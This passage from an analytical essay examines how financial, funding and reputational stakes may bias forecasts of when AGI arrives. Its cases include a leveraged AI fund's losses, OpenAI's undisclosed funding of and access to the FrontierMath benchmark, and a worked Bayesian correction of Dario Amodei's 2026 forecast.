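Some forecasters invest in what they predict. Fortune (2025) described Aschenbrenner's fund as the financial expression of a belief in near AGI. An investor who bought shares and waited would have only a weak interest in what other people thought. But the fund reportedly held about four dollars of investments for each dollar of its own money. With that much borrowing, a 17% fall in its holdings would wipe out two thirds of its capital, and it lost about that share in July 2026. According to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI*, its assets fell from $45 billion to $10 billion. Lenders demanded cash, and the fund had to sell nearly all of its public shares. An investor in that position needs other people to stay optimistic in the short term, even if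 his long-term forecast is right.

The loss is not evidence against Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast, and Stanciuc blames risk management rather than the thesis. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund had again bought a large portfolio of AI-related shares and options by the autumn, so he still has a stake.

Other forecasters sell their analysis. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers paying clients answers within 24 hours. Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and two investment firms. It holds some semiconductor and AI shares, and explains that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its research matters most. The hedge is sensible, but it gives a widely used source of AI data a small stake in chip prices. Its clients presumably pay for accuracy, which gives it a reason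 to avoid bias. Epoch AI discloses all of this voluntarily, so it can easily look more compromised than an organisation that discloses nothing.

Many groups that warn about AI would have trouble raising money if donors came to believe that AGI was fifty years away. Most of a group's funding can come from one donor. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Epoch AI says that it takes no position on whether AI progress is good, but losing that donor would still hurt it. This kind of dependence needn't produce alarming dates, though. The best-known AGI forecast written for Open Philanthropy, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a median of about 2050.

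Skeptics have stakes too. LeCun has a company, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who think it meaningless to put a probability on the risk from AGI, wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Obvious signs of AGI would make that title look mistaken. Book royalties are tiny compared with a founder's shares, but a skeptic who has argued for years that AGI is far off may worry more about being embarrassed than about losing money.

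A university post doesn't guarantee independence either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for large technology companies or received money from them. The paper also examines an article by seventeen researchers that urged governments to demand strong evidence before committing to strict AI rules. The article didn't disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to companies. The five included a vice-president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI businesses. An update in October 2024 said that some authors had other affiliations but didn't name them.

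Casper and colleagues compare such calls for more evidence with the tobacco and oil industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. If they are right, a company has an interest in giving investors early dates and in stressing uncertainty to governments. The undisclosed ties matter where readers have to trust the article's account of the evidence. They don't refute the article, because readers can judge its argument about standards of evidence for themselves.

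Since everyone has some stake, it is useful to compare the size and direction of those stakes. A professor who once had a research grant from Google and a founder with $10 billion of shares both have conflicts of interest, but a reader who assumed the same β for both would be ignoring what she knows about them.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A stake can affect even test scores, which seem to avoid the problem of testimony because a model either solves a problem or doesn't. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. It consisted of original problems that could take a research mathematician hours or days. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, and many people took the result as a sign that AI reasoning had improved sharply.

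OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before the benchmark launched in November but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that an AI company was funding the work, though Epoch AI's contract didn't prohibit telling them. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep the answers from leaking, according to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, but OpenAI, the company most interested in the answers, already had them.

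OpenAI ran the o3 test itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at the time that Epoch AI hadn't yet independently verified the 25% score (quoted in Romer, *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder reports that the agreement was only verbal.

The score may well have been honest. A company that had trained on the answers could have reported much more than 25%, although it might have held back to avoid suspicion. But the result, which looked like data, depended partly on trusting OpenAI not to use the answers, and readers didn't know that.

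Epoch AI has since prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, which makes an independent test possible, and promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors from the start. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a later set of unsolved problems, for which Epoch AI sells access to the solution-checking programs on the same terms to everyone. The main benchmark now carries a notice that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

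Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update to the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems. No conflict of interest is known to have caused these errors, but they may have distorted scores more than OpenAI's access did. A reader who looks only for conflicts of interest will miss such errors.

### What insiders know

Heavy discounting discards what insiders know, and disinterested forecasters have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. This is a serious objection, and the formula for dates shows when it holds.

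In the example, the executive had an ordinary error of 4 years, and the reader was unsure of his bias by 3 years. The squares of these two errors add (4² + 3² = 5²), so his forecast, once corrected for bias, is as informative as one from an unbiased outsider whose typical error is 5 years. If unbiased outsiders are typically wrong by 8 years, the reader should give his corrected forecast more weight than any one of theirs, despite his stake. But if she is unsure of his bias by 8 years instead of 3, his combined error is nearly 9 years, and she should give an outsider's forecast more weight.

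Better inside knowledge can reduce the ordinary error in an executive's forecast, but not the reader's uncertainty about his bias. Even if he knew the exact date, a reader who was unsure of his bias by 3 years would still have an error with a standard deviation of about 2.7 years. Past a certain point, she would learn more from measuring his bias than from his knowing more.

Inside knowledge also helps more with near-term forecasts than with distant ones. Someone who has used a model due for release next spring knows a lot about what AI will do then, but he knows much less about 2035, which depends on research that nobody has done yet. An insider's forecast for the next year therefore deserves a smaller discount than his forecast for the next decade.

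Insiders can also misread their own evidence. One of the most important questions for AGI timelines is how much AI already speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from the laboratories' own researchers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. Even sincere impressions can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by the evaluator METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to ask insiders for measurements.

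The laboratories have records of who or what wrote each piece of code, how many experiments AI agents run and how often those experiments fail. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Outsiders could then check part of the insiders' testimony, and would no longer need to discount that part for the insiders' stake. A company that hints at astonishing private results but won't show them even to a confidential evaluator deserves less benefit of the doubt, though it may have real trade secrets to protect.

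### Independent bodies, markets and disclosure

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They want universities, governments, civil society and international partnerships to share the work so that no single funder can end it. These bodies would rerun influential forecasting models, look for flaws in their assumptions, and hold frequent contests to forecast milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters who did well would then be given more weight on longer-range questions. The contests would be the most valuable part, because they would begin to measure the bias that readers now have to guess. If executives took part, or if organisers entered their public statements for them, a few years of results would show whether they tend to predict dates that are too early, and by how much.

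Money and data are the obstacles. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it went to OpenAI, which could offer both cash and technical expertise. Governments can pay instead, but they have their own interests, such as staying ahead of China. RAND has some stake too. Its report lists RAND, along with Epoch AI and METR, among the organisations whose evaluation work public and philanthropic funders should expand. The report also discloses that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, directed by human researchers who checked and revised it. The recommendation still seems right, and readers can assess its reasons without trusting RAND.

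Prediction markets work poorly over long periods because they tie up traders' money. Suppose a market sells a "yes" contract that pays $1 in nine years if AGI has arrived and a "no" contract that pays $1 if it hasn't, and the two together always cost $1. A trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in nine years is worth 70 cents to her now, so each contract is worth 35 cents. She buys "yes" if it costs less than 35 cents, buys "no" if "yes" costs more than 65 cents, and doesn't trade at prices in between.

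In a prediction market that pays no interest on deposits, an executive with AI shares could push the apparent chance of AGI on a long question from 35% to 65% without giving a trader who believes the chance is 50% any reason to trade against him. On a question that closes in one year, the same trader would trade if the price fell below 48 cents or rose above 52. Paying interest on deposits would narrow the range on long questions, and having more traders would make any manipulation more expensive.

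Forecasting websites such as Metaculus score their users instead of taking bets, so nobody has to tie up money. They still need a definition of AGI precise enough for someone to judge whether it has been met. Sarma and colleagues think this favours narrower targets, which AI will reach sooner, and probably makes the dates too early compared with surveys that define AGI more broadly. The median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but its definition sets a lower standard than many people mean by AGI.

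Disclosure rules would take little effort to follow. At a minimum, they could require a published forecast to state the forecaster's employer, investments and funders, whether a funder saw the data first, and whether a funder could delay or prevent publication. FrontierMath would not have met the last two requirements. If the coin-jar experiments are a guide, such statements would help researchers who compare forecasts more than the people who hear the forecasts.

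It is better to remove the opportunity for bias than to disclose it. If a sponsor doesn't have the answers to a test, nobody needs to estimate how tempted it was to use them. Independently testing the exact model that customers will get also removes an opportunity for bias. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking in 2025. The version it released was substantially different. A rule that the ranking could include only released models would have been more useful than disclosing that Meta had chosen the version.

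### One executive's forecast

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields in one to two years. The table lists six questions to ask about that forecast.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What will happen, and by when? | Nobel-level work in several fields between January 2027 and January 2028. The dates are clear, but someone has to judge the level. |
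| What does the speaker gain if people believe it? | Help with fundraising, a few weeks before Anthropic raised $30 billion. It could also bring regulation. |
| Which parts can readers check? | What released models achieve in science and mathematics, but not how much they speed up Anthropic's own research. |
| Has the date moved as the stake grew? | Hardly. A year earlier he gave two to three years for a similar milestone, which is the same period. |
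| Who agrees for separate reasons? | Few people. Other company heads share his incentives, and an expert panel expected a stricter milestone around 2050. |
| How much does the answer depend on the assumed bias? | By almost three years, in the calculation below. |

Amodei's forecast date has stayed steady, which counts in his favour. Anthropic became far more valuable during 2025, so if his forecasts simply followed his stake, they should have become bolder. This doesn't rule out a constant bias, which would also leave the date steady.

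Suppose that a reader in January 2026 expected this milestone in 6 years, with an uncertainty of 4 years. She takes the middle of Amodei's range, 1.5 years, and gives him an ordinary error of only 2 years because he sees the models early. She guesses that his forecast is 2 years too early, with an uncertainty of 2 years. Her new estimate is 4.3 years, or spring 2030. Without any correction for bias, it would be 2.4 years, or mid-2028. If she assumes no average bias but stays unsure about it, she gets January 2029, and if she assumes a bias of 4 years, she gets autumn 2031. All of these dates fall between Amodei's and her original 2032, so even a heavily discounted forecast should change her estimate.

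A reader who makes the calculation in December 2026 should give Amodei's forecast much less weight. The public has now used models that only insiders could see in January, so he has lost most of his advantage.
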